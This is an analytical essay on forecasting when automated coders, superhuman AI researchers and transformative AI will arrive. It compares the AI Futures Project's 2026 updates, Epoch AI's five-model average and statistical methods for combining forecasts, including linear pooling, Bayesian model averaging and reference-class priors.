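In August 2026 the AI Futures Project added two other ways to estimate the requirement. One uses uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's programmers. An uplift of 1 means no help, so the model is based on how fast the excess over 1 doubles. Kokotajlo estimated that uplift was currently 2, that the excess doubled every five months, and that an automated coder would correspond to an uplift of 20. The excess would have to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, so the automated coder would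 arrive in May 2028.

The starting uplift is uncertain. A METR study found an uplift of only 1.04 to 1.2, which METR thinks is too low because programmers who expected to benefit from AI were less willing to take part. Anthropic's staff estimated their own uplift at 4. With the same doubling time, a starting uplift of 1.1 gives late 2029 and one of 4 gives September 2027, a two-year range that is much narrower than the disagreement about time horizons would suggest.

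The other addition relates the leading AI company's revenue to the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines many benchmarks. Revenue has risen about tenfold for every 15 points on the index. The forecasters guess how much revenue would accompany an automated coder and extend the curve to that level. In comments on the AI Futures Project's post, several readers argued that revenue can rise with adoption or generous financing even when ability doesn't improve. The forecasters accept part of this argument and give uplift the most weight.

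All three methods produced similar dates, and Kokotajlo became somewhat more confident as a result. Their agreement is useful evidence about the compute requirement but much weaker evidence about the date, because all three methods rely on the same projection of effective compute.

### The forecasts in 2026

The forecasts moved earlier three times in 2026, though only slightly in August. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for an automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028 and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. Newer AI models had followed a faster trend in time horizons, and Kokotajlo had lowered his estimate of the time horizon an automated coder needs from three years to one.

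The largest change came in November. METR had examined Anthropic's research and found that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had from March 2024 to October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, according to the summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026). METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) take this to mean that AI was making progress 1.7 times as fast. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of the model, Kokotajlo's, had given a speed-up that large by November a probability of under 4%.

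The team then kept only the simulations that matched the 1.7-fold figure. The median arrival date for a superhuman AI researcher in those simulations is February 2027. Simpler extrapolations give dates from July 2027 to mid-2028.

The table shows the forecasts before and after METR's report. A reader copied the August dates for the first two milestones from the project's website. Those dates come from the uplift version of the model with Kokotajlo's settings. The August date for TED-AI reflects Kokotajlo's overall view.

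| Milestone | August 2026: median (10th to 90th percentile) | November 2026: overall views |
|---|---|---|
| Automated coder | October 2027 (November 2026 to May 2031) | – |
| Superhuman AI researcher | November 2028 (April 2027 to September 2036) | Likely during 2027 |
| TED-AI | November 2028 | 35–65% before 2028 |

Filtering simulations in this way applies Bayes' rule, but it can only select from futures that the model already contains. When so few simulations fit the evidence, the model's structure may be wrong, not just its settings. Lifland and colleagues considered both explanations and reached no firm conclusion. Davidson, whose takeoff model has the same kind of feedback, also made a "strong update towards shorter timelines" in *Updates from METR report* (2026).

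### What the models leave out

In all of these simulations, enough effective compute eventually produces the milestone. The simulations vary the amount, but no setting in the model represents a world where AGI depends on an idea that more computation and faster research do not bring. Kokotajlo says current systems may lack the ability to learn continually on the job and to learn from as little data as people do, but he thinks automated researchers could soon supply both abilities. If he is wrong, AGI could be a long way off.

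The model is particularly weak on the step from AI research to other fields. In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) objects that it treats TED-AI as simply the next milestone after the superhuman AI researcher, although progress in other fields may have to wait for data from those fields. METR's report covered only AI research, so it provides no evidence against such a delay. The AI Futures Project itself calls this part of the model very rough.

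The models also leave out a halt to investment. In the Direct Approach, spending slows near its ceiling but never collapses. Since August 2026 the AI Futures Project has made its forecasts conditional on development going as fast as is technically feasible, which excludes a ban or a deliberate slowdown. An unconditional forecast has to include the chance of a halt. For example, Brendan Halstead, another of the model's authors, gives an 80% chance of an automated coder by January 2035. A reader who sees a 25% chance of a halt lasting beyond that date would lower the figure to 60%.

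These forecasts also depend on how compute translates into ability. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) found that the AI Futures Model's conclusions largely hold when the model is simplified, but named the relation between effective compute and the automation of real tasks as one of two key uncertainties. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) found that, at an 80% success rate, time horizons extrapolated from benchmarks were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's.

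If real-world horizons also doubled every four months, a 33-fold error would mean a delay of only about 20 months. But Naam found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the extrapolation predicted, and with slower growth the delay keeps increasing. This problem affects forecasts based on uplift less because they start from work inside the companies.

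Most of the omitted factors would delay arrival, and some could do so by decades or prevent it, so leaving them out removes probability mainly from the late end of the distribution. The AI Futures Project follows a rule of thumb that a trend will probably last about as long as it already has, and says it would never confidently extend the time-horizon trend by thirty years. Yet the simulations run into the 2050s and beyond, so the late tail covers the years for which the project has least confidence in its model. Sarma and colleagues add that nobody has independently validated the influential models, and that the field has few resolved forecasts to check them against.

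### A model's output and its author's view

People who build compute-requirement models do not simply adopt the results as their own forecasts. Epoch AI says the Direct Approach's figures are not its developers' all-things-considered views. The AI Futures Project publishes both its model results and its all-things-considered forecasts, so readers can see the size of the adjustment.

In December 2025, the model with Lifland's settings gave a median of late 2030 and a 90th percentile of 2062. Lifland's overall view was later, with a median of mid-2032 and a 90th percentile of 2085, mainly to allow for unknown mistakes in the model and shortages of training data. Kokotajlo kept the model's median but widened the spread in both directions, leaving a 6% chance of no AGI by 2050. In August 2026, Halstead lowered the model's probability of an automated coder by January 2030 from 70% to 60%, and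 by January 2035 from nearly 90% to 80%. The second change roughly doubles the probability that an automated coder arrives after January 2035.

Such corrections rest on judgement and can turn out wrong. Lifland had made a similar correction to an earlier model and was glad of it by December 2025. Eleven months later, a superhuman AI researcher looked likely in 2027, so the December 2025 correction seemed to have been in the wrong direction.

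Anyone combining a compute forecast with a reference-class prior has to choose between the model's raw output and the author's overall view. The raw output is the better starting point because the overall view already includes an allowance for obstacles outside the model. The prior's long tail represents many of the same obstacles, so combining it with the overall view would count them twice.

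## Averaging the forecasts as rival models

Epoch AI's 2023 review averaged the outputs of five models, treating each model as a separate account of how AI might develop. The method is simple, and each weight has a clear meaning. But it assumes that exactly one account is right, which is hard to reconcile with the nature of Davidson's prior. It can also produce contradictory probabilities if the forecaster keeps the same weights as years pass.

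### The five models and their weights

Every model rests on assumptions. If exactly one set of assumptions is correct, the probability of TAI by a given date is a sum with one term for each model:

P(TAI) = P(assumptions of model 1) × P(TAI given those assumptions) + … + P(assumptions of model N) × P(TAI given those assumptions)

For example, someone who gives 60% weight to Cotra's assumptions and 40% to Davidson's gets a probability of TAI by 2100 of 0.6 × 78% + 0.4 × 20%, or about 55%.

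Eight Epoch AI staff members each judged how likely each model's assumptions and methods were to be "essentially accurate". Epoch AI scaled each person's answers into weights that added up to 1, then averaged the weights across the eight.

Four of the models were Cotra's biological anchors, Davidson's semi-informative prior, the insights-based model and the phase-transition model. The fifth forecasts whole brain emulation, a computer simulation of a human brain detailed enough to do what the brain does. It estimates when there will be powerful enough hardware, a project that can pay for it, detailed enough brain scans, and enough neuroscience to interpret them. Emulation arrives when the last of these does. The staff gave this model little weight because recent AI progress has had little to do with emulating brains and the model relied on projections of computing power that had not come true.

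| Model | Average weight | Range across staff | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological anchors | 0.50 | 0.14–0.83 | 8% | 47% | 78% |
| Semi-informative prior | 0.28 | 0.08–0.50 | 6% | 11% | 20% |
| Phase transitions | 0.16 | 0.04–0.29 | 3% | 8% | 21% |
| Insights-based | 0.03 | 0–0.15 | 4% | 8% | 15% |
| Whole brain emulation | 0.03 | 0–0.07 | 1% | 25% | 88% |
| **Published average** | | | **8%** | **27%** | **54%** |

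The median of the published average is 2089, almost four decades after Cotra's.

All eight people gave most of their weight to biological anchors and the semi-informative prior together, but they divided it between the two very differently. The person who gave biological anchors the most weight gave it 0.83 and the prior 0.08. With those weights, the figures in the table average to 7% by 2030, 41% by 2050 and 69% by 2100. The person who gave it the least weight gave it 0.14 and the prior 0.43, which lowers the averages to 5%, 16% and 33%. Both worked for the same organisation and looked at the same five models, yet one would have called TAI this century likely and the other unlikely.

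Epoch AI described all five models as roughly "prior-forming", meaning that they provide a starting point for a judgement. It separately combined the overall opinions of experts and forecasters, which it called "posterior-forming", by taking the geometric mean of their odds. The median of that second average was 2045, 44 years earlier than the median of the models' average. Epoch AI therefore did not intend the average of the five models as its final view. By labelling them all prior-forming, it also gave Cotra's model the same standing as Davidson's, although Davidson regards her report as evidence for revising his prior.

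### The curves behind the published figures

The published average does not follow from the other figures in the table. No model gives more than 8% by 2030, and four give less, so their weighted average must be below 8%. It is about 6%. The same calculation gives 29% for 2050 and 51% for 2100, while Epoch AI published 27% and 54%.

The differences come from the curves that Epoch AI used to fill the gaps in the forecasts. It fitted a gamma distribution, a standard way to describe waiting times, to each model's known pairs of year and probability, then averaged the curves. A gamma distribution has only two parameters, so a curve fitted to three or more points usually misses some of them slightly.

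The procedure came from AI Impacts, which had used it in a 2022 survey of AI researchers. Each researcher answered three questions about when machines would reach a high level of intelligence, and AI Impacts fitted a gamma distribution to each person's answers. It then mixed the distributions with equal weight, which gave a median wait of 36.6 years. AI Impacts' later analysis, *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, replaced the gamma distributions with flexible curves that match each set of answers exactly, which changed the overall survey results only a little.

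That is reassuring about dates near the fitted points, but less so about dates centuries away. A gamma distribution always adds up to 100%, so it implies that TAI will arrive eventually. Davidson's forecast puts a 10% initial weight on AGI being impossible, which the fitted curve cannot represent. The gamma distribution's tail also falls off roughly exponentially, much faster than the power law in Davidson's tail. The published average reaches 90% in 3022, but that date depends heavily on the choice of curve. Epoch AI warns that the extrapolation has "an important subjective component" and probably misrepresents some of the forecasters' beliefs.

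### The case for averaging

The main reason to average is that any single model might be wrong in ways its own probabilities don't reflect. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) argues that an expert's calculated probability of an event is really the probability given that the expert's argument is sound. The theory could be mistaken, the model could leave something out, or the arithmetic could contain an error. If the chance of such a flaw is much larger than the calculated probability, the calculation is a poor guide to the real risk. The paper uses estimates of the danger from the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator, as its test case.

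The same reasoning applies to the late end of a compute forecast. Suppose a compute model gives a 1% chance that TAI has not arrived by 2100, and a forecaster thinks there is a 10% chance that the model is badly flawed. The forecaster's probability of a late arrival then depends much more on what they would expect if the model were flawed than on the 1%. To average the forecasts, the forecaster has to state that expectation.

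Averaging also preserves a long tail. Davidson's prior leaves an 80% chance of no AGI by 2100. With a weight of 0.28, it adds 22 percentage points to the averaged probability of that outcome, regardless of the other four forecasts. Its influence grows in the very long run, because the models with faster-falling tails have almost no probability left to contribute. Davidson notes that a mixture of his own rules eventually declines at the rate of the rule with the fewest virtual successes. He compares this to the result in economics that someone unsure which interest rate to use for discounting the distant future should end up using the lowest rate they think possible.

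The weights are also easy to inspect. Epoch AI published all eight sets, so a reader who disagrees with the average can see whose weights led to it and try different ones. This is harder when a forecaster shifts a model's median by a few years to allow for unknown mistakes.

Linear averaging also has the practical advantage that the averaged probabilities for separate periods still add up to the averaged probability for the whole span. *Aggregating Learned Probabilistic Beliefs* (2013) lists this among its attractive properties. Cotra gives 47% to arrival by 2050 and 31% to the next fifty years, while Davidson gives 11% and 9%. With equal weights, the averages are 29% and 20%, which add up to 49%. Averaging their totals for arrival by 2100, 78% and 20%, also gives 49%. According to *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022), logarithmic pooling, which includes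 the geometric mean of odds, lacks this property.

None of this helps in choosing the weights. *Aggregating Learned Probabilistic Beliefs* reports that critics often call the usual ways of choosing them ad hoc. The same criticism could apply to Epoch AI's exercise, because Epoch AI's staff had no record of past successes and failures from which to estimate how often models like these are right.

### Whether exactly one model is right

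Epoch AI's formula is correct if the models' assumptions are mutually exclusive and exhaustive, so that exactly one set must be true. But more than one of the five models' sets of assumptions could be true, or all five could be false.

Whole brain emulation shows the problem most clearly. In a comment on Epoch AI's forum post about the review, one reader pointed out that emulation is a separate route to TAI. It could succeed whether or not Cotra is right about the computation needed to train a neural network. Separate routes make arrival more likely than any one of them does alone, but an average always falls somewhere between its highest and lowest components. If the two routes were independent, a 78% chance by one and an 88% chance by the other would give a 97% chance of TAI by 2100. An equal average gives 83%. (The routes are not really independent. Epoch AI notes that there would be less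 reason to pay for brain emulation if machine learning had already produced TAI.)

Another commenter replied that many of the other models, including the outside-view models, already allow for brain emulation implicitly. That is true, since Davidson's observer doesn't care how AGI comes about. But it makes the problem worse, because a model that includes brain emulation cannot be an alternative to one about brain emulation. The error in the published average is small only because the staff gave the emulation model a weight of 0.03.

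The three outside-view models also overlap. They could all be right at once, with AI insights accumulating at a steady rate, economic growth shifting as it has before, and Davidson's reference classes being well chosen. Epoch AI's staff gave these models a combined weight of 0.47, but might have given some of that weight to biological anchors if Epoch had listed only one of the three. The length of the tail therefore depends partly on how many similar models researchers happen to have published.

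The models also fail to cover every possibility. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 40% chance that Cotra's assumptions are accurate, a 20% chance that Davidson's are, and a 40% chance that neither set is. Scaling the first two weights to add up to 1 gives a 59% chance of TAI by 2100. This is right only if the forecaster would also say 59% when neither set is accurate. If they would say 90% in that case, the total should be 71%, and if they would say 10%, 39%. Ord and colleagues' argument applies to a list of models as well as to a single model, so a careful average should include an entry for "none of these", with its own arrival distribution.

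Treating the forecasts as rivals has a more basic problem, because Davidson's prior describes only what his isolated observer should believe, not what AGI requires. Davidson could be right about what someone who had never seen Cotra's report should believe even if Cotra is right about every detail of the computation AGI needs.

As an analogy, suppose it rains on 30% of April days in a city, and a meteorologist who has looked at the radar gives a 90% chance of rain this afternoon. The 30% is a base rate, not a competing theory of the weather, so someone who trusts the radar has no reason to average the two numbers. They would use the 30% if the radar were broken.

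The comparison suggests that the average can be justified if the forecaster treats the weight on Davidson's prior as the probability that the compute model is uninformative, in which case they fall back on the base rates. The compute model is either informative or not, so these possibilities are exclusive and exhaustive. However, Epoch AI's staff were answering a different question. Someone could reasonably think that both Davidson's and Cotra's methods are sound, and Epoch AI's scaling would turn this into a weight of 0.5 on each. If the weight on Davidson's prior is instead the probability that the compute model is uninformative, the same person should give nearly all the weight to Cotra's.

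The rescue also requires that the compute model's failure reveals nothing about when AGI will arrive. That would be true if the model failed because of a random calculation error, but not if it failed because AGI depends on ideas that more computation doesn't bring. In the second case, AGI is probably further away than Davidson's prior suggests, because the prior also counts growth in computation as progress.

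One reader of Epoch AI's review argued on the forum LessWrong that forecasters influence one another so much that they form an echo chamber, and therefore gave much more weight to outside-view models such as Davidson's. This objection is strongest for the expert opinions, which often draw on Cotra's model. It is weaker for the five models, although Cotra and Davidson were colleagues and he thanks her for comments on his report.

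### The red button

Even if exactly one model is right, the forecaster has to decide whether the weights should change as years pass without AGI. Bayes' rule says they should:

new weight on a model = (old weight × likelihood under that model) ÷ (sum of the same product over all models)

Statisticians call this use of updated weights Bayesian model averaging. Davidson at first thought updating was optional and keeping the weights static might even be better, but he changed his mind after working through an example.

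The example is a variation on his red button. Under one theory, each press has a 50% chance of making a popping sound, and under the other, the button never makes a sound. Alex gives each theory a weight of 50% and never changes the weights.

Alex is 50% sure that the button never makes a sound, so the chance of at least one pop in the first three presses can't be more than 50%. But Alex's weights never change, so when the presses are taken one at a time, each has a 25% chance of a pop, the average of 50% and 0%. The chance of three silences is then 0.75 × 0.75 × 0.75, or 42%, which leaves a 58% chance of at least one pop and contradicts the 50% limit.

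The mistake comes at the second press. The first press had a 50% chance of silence if the button can pop and was certain to be silent if it can't, so that silence should have lowered the weight on the theory that the button can pop.

| Press, if all earlier ones were silent | Chance of a pop, static weights | Updated weight on "the button can pop" | Chance of a pop, updated weights |
|---|---|---|---|
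| First | 25% | 1/2 | 25% |
| Second | 25% | 1/3 | 17% |
| Third | 25% | 1/5 | 10% |
| **At least one pop in three** | **58%** | | **44%** |

The 44% agrees with the direct calculation. If the button can pop, the chance of at least one pop in three presses is 7/8, and half of 7/8 is about 44%.

The inconsistency could cost Alex money. A ticket pays £1 if any of the three presses makes a pop. Alex would sell this ticket for 44p when judging the three presses together, but would pay 58p for a series of bets with the same payoff when judging the presses one at a time. A bookmaker who makes both trades gains 14p whether or not there is a pop.

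Static weights also give the wrong answer after a success. The first press has a 1/4 chance of popping. A pop proves that the button works, which raises the chance for the second press to 1/2, so the chance that both pop is 1/8. With static weights, Alex would leave the second chance at 1/4 and get 1/16.

The same problem arises with AGI forecasts. A forecaster can average the models' probabilities of AGI by the end of 2022. Or they can average the probabilities of AGI in 2021, average the probabilities of AGI in 2022 given none in 2021, and combine the two averages. With static weights, the two methods generally give different results.

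*Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* describes this as a known inconsistency of linear averaging. Averaging experts' probabilities after each expert has updated on new data gives a different result from averaging first and then updating. Some statisticians reply that an average of several people's beliefs is nobody's belief, so it need not behave like one person's probabilities. That argument might excuse the inconsistency in an average of the views of Epoch AI's eight staff members, but it doesn't apply to Alex or any other single forecaster who divides their own confidence between models.

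### How much updating changes the forecast

Davidson measured the effect by mixing versions of his rule that had different first-trial probabilities. In each mixture, the versions began with equal weights in 1956, and each calendar year counted as one trial.

| First-trial probabilities | Updated weights in 2020 | AGI by 2036, updated weights | AGI by 2036, static weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/10, 1/100 and 1/1000 | 7.4%, 36% and 56% | 5.4% | 9.5% |
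| 1/10 and 1/100 | 17% and 83% | 10% | 13% |
| 1/100 and 1/1000 | 39% and 61% | 4.4% | 5.2% |
| 1/1000 and 1/10,000 | 49% and 51% | 0.80% | 0.82% |

The largest difference is in the first row. The rule with a first-trial probability of 1/10 gave an 88% chance of AGI by 2020, so the 64 years of failure cut its weight from a third to 7.4%. This rule also gives the highest chance for the years to 2036, at 18%, compared with 8.9% and 1.5% for the other two. Static weights average the three figures equally, even though the 1/10 rule fit the 64 years of failure worse than the others.

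A forecaster can get the same 5.4% without explicitly updating any weights. As of 1956, the three rules give chances of 2.2%, 5.4% and 1.4% that AGI arrives between 2021 and 2036, which average to 3.0%. Their chances of no AGI by the end of 2020 are 12%, 61% and 94%, which average to 56%. Dividing 3.0% by 56% gives 5.4%. Averaging the complete distributions and then conditioning on no AGI by the end of 2020 has the same effect as updating the weights.

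Updating the weights makes less than a percentage point of difference within Davidson's favoured range of first-trial probabilities, 1/1000 to 1/100. None of those rules gave AGI by 2020 a high probability, so the failures give little reason to prefer one to another. Updating the weights does make the overall forecast fall more after failures, because each rule's own estimate already falls. Davidson found that raising the number of virtual successes by about 0.2 would offset this.

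He also mixed rules that count different things. One rule in each mixture counted calendar years, with a first-trial probability of 1/300, and the other varied. The table shows four of these mixtures. Those that count computation assume that spending on the largest training run rises to $100 billion by 2036.

| Second rule, and when its count begins | AGI by 2036, static weights | AGI by 2036, updated weights | Weight on second rule in 2020 |
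|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher-years growing 21% a year, from 1956 | 7.6% | 6.8% | 38% |
| The same, from 2000 | 9.9% | 9.7% | 48% |
| Computation, with many trials a year, from 1956 | 13% | 8.3% | 23% |
| Computation, from the point when training runs passed 10²¹ FLOP | 13% | 14% | 55% |

Late start-times almost remove the difference between static and updated weights. A rule that starts counting in 2000 makes no prediction about the previous 44 years, so it loses no weight because AGI didn't arrive in them. In the last row, the count starts only when a training run uses as much computation as running a human brain for two weeks, since Davidson supposes that developers would need at least that long to debug an AGI. Training runs passed this threshold only shortly before 2020, so the rule assigned almost no probability to AGI arriving by then, and its weight rises slightly.

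Compute-requirement models behave much like rules with a late start. Biological anchors gives AI little chance of becoming transformative before developers can afford a great deal of computation, so decades of failure with small computers hardly count against it. Its weight starts to fall only if TAI fails to arrive in years when the model gave it a substantial chance. If biological anchors and Davidson's prior share the weight in the proportions that Epoch AI's staff gave them, biological anchors has 64% in 2023. If TAI still hasn't arrived, biological anchors has 64% in 2030, because the two forecasts give nearly the same probability of TAI by then, and 52% in 2050.

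### When none of the models is true

Whether the models are mutually exclusive matters again once the weights are updated. Minka (2002), in *Bayesian model averaging is not model combination*, explains that the method assumes exactly one hypothesis produced all the data. It spreads weight across several hypotheses only because there isn't yet enough data to identify the true one. As data accumulates, the method moves towards putting all the weight on a single hypothesis.

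Minka illustrates the danger with three overlapping circles. A point belongs to a class if it lies inside at least two of them, and each circle serves as a hypothesis about which points belong. No single circle classifies every point correctly, but a majority vote among the three does. Bayesian model averaging gets worse at this task as it receives more data, because it shifts weight from the equal vote to whichever circle fits slightly better. If one hypothesis is wrong 20% of the time and another 19.99%, the second eventually gets all the weight.

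*Using stacking to average Bayesian predictive distributions* (Yao, Vehtari and colleagues, 2017) makes the same distinction more generally. Bayesian model averaging is appropriate when one of the listed models is true but nobody knows which. When the true model is missing, the weights converge on the listed model that comes closest to it, even if a mixture would predict better. The AI forecasts almost certainly fall into the second case, because nobody believes that the difficulty of AGI follows Davidson's formula exactly or that one of Cotra's six anchors is precisely right.

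For such cases Yao and colleagues recommend stacking, which chooses the weights that make the mixture predict best. It tests the weights by leaving out each observation in turn and scoring how well the mixture predicts it from the rest. But stacking needs many observations, and AGI will arrive for the first time only once. A forecaster could apply stacking to predictions that resolve sooner, such as the price of computation or the length of task that AI can complete. Davidson's prior makes no predictions about these, however, so the forecaster couldn't use them to compare it with a compute model.

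The danger that Minka describes is remote here, because it comes from a large amount of data and a year without AGI is one weak observation. The shift from 64% to 52% over 27 years is far from a collapse onto a single model. More detailed evidence about AI progress could move the weights much faster, and then it would matter more that both models are only approximations.

Yao and colleagues would ideally build one larger model that contains the separate models as special cases. They treat averaging as a simpler option for when that takes too much work.

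### What the red-button proof rules out

Alex's contradiction comes from applying static weights to one press after another while also treating each weight as the probability that a theory is true. Dropping either practice removes the contradiction.

Suppose that God tosses a new coin before every press to decide whether the button can make a sound that time. Silence on the first press then gives no evidence about the second. Each press has a 25% chance of making a pop, so 58% is the correct probability of at least one pop in three presses. Static weights would suit AGI in the same way if the question of which model is right were settled anew each year. That is hard to believe, because if AGI depends mainly on computation in 2030, it probably will in 2031 too.

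So a forecaster who treats the weights as probabilities that the models are right cannot average the models using the same weights in every period. Davidson's 9.5% is a two-period example of this averaging, since it reuses the 1956 weights in 2020, after 64 years of evidence.

The proof doesn't rule out averaging whole distributions once, as Epoch AI did. Its staff chose their weights around the start of 2023, when they could take the failures up to then into account. The average uses those weights for all later dates. The resulting distribution is internally consistent, so any fault in it comes from the weights, the fitted curves or the assumption that exactly one model is right.

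A forecaster who updates the average later could repeat Alex's mistake by reusing the original weights. Suppose TAI hasn't arrived by 2030, and the forecaster recalculates each model's chance of arrival by 2050 and applies the weights of 0.50 and 0.28 again. The error would be tiny, because the models give almost the same probability to arrival in the 2020s. Reusing the weights in 2050, still with no TAI, would give biological anchors 64% of the weight shared by the two main models, when it should have 52%. The forecaster should instead keep the 2023 distribution, remove the probability it gave to past years, and scale up the rest.

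## Using the reference class as a prior and the compute model as evidence

A forecaster can start from Davidson's prior and update it using a compute model as evidence, instead of averaging the two forecasts. Davidson intended his prior to be used this way, and the method doesn't require treating the forecasts as competing. The difficulty is deciding how far to move the probabilities. That depends on how the forecaster thinks compute models go wrong, and one natural assumption gives the same result as the linear average.

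### Davidson's account of updating

Davidson calls his result a starting point for someone who has not yet looked at evidence from inside AI research. A reader who starts at, for example, 5% can then ask whether the other evidence supports a higher probability, a lower one, or neither clearly.

His appendix on updating covers several kinds of evidence. Expert surveys gave higher probabilities for the coming decades than his prior, so readers should raise their probabilities to the extent that they trust the surveys. American income per head has grown at a very steady rate for 150 years, which counts against a coming transformation, but several models fitted to the long-run growth of the world economy predict much faster growth this century. The limits of AI systems in 2021 counted against AGI in the next few years. How strongly depended on how large the reader thought the gap to AGI was,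 how fast and steadily AI was improving, and how sure the reader was of all this.

Davidson also discusses Cotra's report and advises readers who find it convincing to move towards her probabilities, which he describes as "slightly higher" than his for the coming decades. That is fair for 2030 (her 8% against his 6%) but not for 2050 (47% against 11%), so how far readers move matters a great deal. He gives no formula for this, only the general remark that the more confidence readers have in inside-view arguments, the less they will rely on his report.

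Davidson works through one update in full. Someone who looked at the best AI systems in 2021 might have concluded that AGI was at least five years away. His simplest way to include this judgement is to condition on no AGI by the end of 2025 instead of 2020, which cuts his central estimate of the probability of AGI by 2036 from 8.0% to 4.6%. The two figures imply that the prior placed about 3.6 percentage points on 2021 to 2025. The update removes those points and scales up the remaining 96.4, so the 4.4 points on 2026 to 2036 become 4.6%. By the same arithmetic, the probability of arrival after 2100 or never rises from 80% to 83%.

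In Bayesian terms, this update assigns zero likelihood to arrival by 2025 and equal likelihood to every later date. The update is unusually easy because the forecaster only has to name a year. Epoch AI notes that Davidson considers the prior's near-term probabilities too high because the framework ignores how far current systems are from AGI. Correcting for this moves probability later, while Cotra's report moves it earlier. A reader in 2021 who accepted both would have lowered the chance of AGI in the next five years and raised it for the decades after.

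Some evidence is good enough to make a prior pointless. Davidson gives the example of predicting when the next iPhone will be released after the date has been announced. He also sees little use for his method where people can measure how far they have come and how fast they are progressing, as with the number of transistors on a chip. Compute-requirement models are meant to make forecasting AGI a problem of that kind, and the more they succeed, the less base rates matter.

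Nobody appears to have published a full formal update of Davidson's prior on a compute model. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), for example, contrasts Cotra's inside view with Davidson's outside view but does not combine them. The general problem of combining such views is much older than either forecast, and psychologists and statisticians have worked on it.

### Correcting a forecast towards its reference class

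*Intuitive Prediction* (Kahneman and Tversky, 1977) proposed a procedure for correcting experts' forecasts. People rely mostly on the details of a case, such as a new novel's author, style and plot, even when those details are scanty and unreliable. They give too little weight to base rates, such as how well novels usually sell. This is one reason plans overrun. A building opens on time only if there are no late deliveries, strikes or unusual weather. Each of these is unlikely, but the chance of at least one may be substantial.

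To apply the procedure, the forecaster picks a reference class, estimates the range of outcomes in it and makes an intuitive estimate for the case at hand. The forecaster then judges how well such estimates predict outcomes, and moves the estimate towards the class average to match:

corrected estimate = class average + ρ × (intuitive estimate − class average)

Here ρ is the correlation between predictions and outcomes. If ρ is 0, the intuitive estimates have no predictive value, and the forecaster should always give the class average. If ρ is 1, the estimates need no correction.

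In Kahneman and Tversky's example, an expert expects a book to sell 12,000 copies, in a category where the average is 4,000. The expert also thinks they could pick the better seller from a pair of manuscripts 80% of the time. Doubling 0.8 and subtracting 1 gives a rough correlation of 0.6, so the corrected estimate is 4,000 + 0.6 × 8,000, or 8,800 copies.

The range that remains for a single case is √(1 − ρ²) times as wide as the range for the whole class. When the correlation ρ is 0.4, it is still 92% as wide. Many of Kahneman and Tversky's students found this hard to believe, because they expected a moderately good predictor to narrow the range much more.

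Davidson's advice has a similar structure, with Cotra's model in place of the expert's intuition. But the procedure doesn't suit AGI well. Kahneman and Tversky listed the date of a cure for leukaemia among problems that are "essentially unique", with little or no relevant record of similar cases, and AGI is at least as unusual. There is also no long run of past AGI forecasts to calculate ρ from. When there is no such record, they suggest comparing the quantity with others of known predictability, on a scale from stock prices, which are nearly unpredictable, to the temperature a day or two ahead. Placing the arrival of AGI near the temperature end would be hard to defend. They also say that nobody had systematically tested their procedure.

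One of their suggestions does help. Development projects in different industries are easier to compare by how far they ran over budget than by cost. A forecaster could similarly compare past compute-based forecasts by how far off they were. Moravec's 1988 forecast of human-level machines by 2010 is already about 16 years late, while Kurzweil's and Legg's forecasts of arrival in the late 2020s could still prove about right. These cases are too few to calculate a correlation, but they show that a compute forecast can be badly wrong.

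### Expert opinions as data

Statisticians have asked how a decision maker should revise a probability after hearing an expert's. *The Consensus of Subjective Probability Distributions* considers a decision maker who knows little about a question, consults several experts and needs to merge their answers into a single distribution for a Bayesian analysis. Another approach treats each expert's answer as an observation. The decision maker judges how probable that answer would be if the event were going to happen, and if it were not. Cooke (2007) describes a related aim in structured expert judgement, which uses transparent rules so that expert opinions can serve as scientific data.

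*Combining Expert Judgments*, which builds on a framework P. A. Morris published in 1974, derives a simple rule for a single expert. The decision maker multiplies their own probability for each value by the expert's, then rescales the results to add up to 100%. The rule requires the expert to be calibrated, so that, for example, events the expert gives a 30% chance happen about 30% of the time.

*Calibration and the Aggregation of Probabilities* objects that this kind of rule cannot account for dependence between the two opinions. If the decision maker and the expert learned what they know from the same book, multiplying their probabilities counts the book's evidence twice. The paper adds that Morris wanted to avoid working out a complicated likelihood, but that calibrating the expert properly requires doing so.

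Linear averaging can also be a form of updating. Genest and Schervish (1985), in *Modeling Expert Judgments for Bayesian Updating*, show that it follows from Bayes' theorem if the decision maker has specified only the average of the probabilities they expect to hear from the experts and requires the formula to meet a consistency condition. If the experts' opinions are independent of one another given whether the event happens, the theorem leads to a multiplicative formula instead.

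The meaning of the weights in such an average is less settled. Romeijn's *An Interpretation of Weights in Linear Opinion Pooling* also represents the average as a Bayesian update. Under certain assumptions, it equates the weights with how strongly each person's judgement tends towards the truth, an idea from Condorcet's theorem about majority votes by juries. *Testimony as evidence* defends the average against several charges that it conflicts with Bayes' rule, but finds that the defence needs an "extremely nuanced interpretation" of the weights.

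### A compute model that is either sound or useless

The simplest assumption is that the compute model either works or doesn't. Let r be the probability that it is sound. Ord and colleagues express the chance of an event X, given an argument about it, as

P(X) = P(sound) × P(X if sound) + P(unsound) × P(X if unsound)

For this purpose, X is the arrival of AGI by some date. Suppose that a sound model overrides the prior completely, and that a forecaster who learned that the model was unsound would go back to the prior. Then

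P(AGI by the date) = r × model's probability + (1 − r) × prior's probability

This is a linear average with weights r and 1 − r, and if r is the same for every date, the whole distribution is the same as under averaging. If r is 0.6, Cotra's 78% and Davidson's 20% for 2100 give 55%, as they did when 0.6 was a weight in an average. A forecaster who switches from averaging to this kind of updating therefore interprets the weight differently but gets the same result.

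The assumptions are strong. The model's entire distribution has to be sound, including the late end. A model that estimates the computing requirement correctly could still give the wrong dates if investment collapsed. As with the average, an unsound model must also provide no information about when AGI will arrive.

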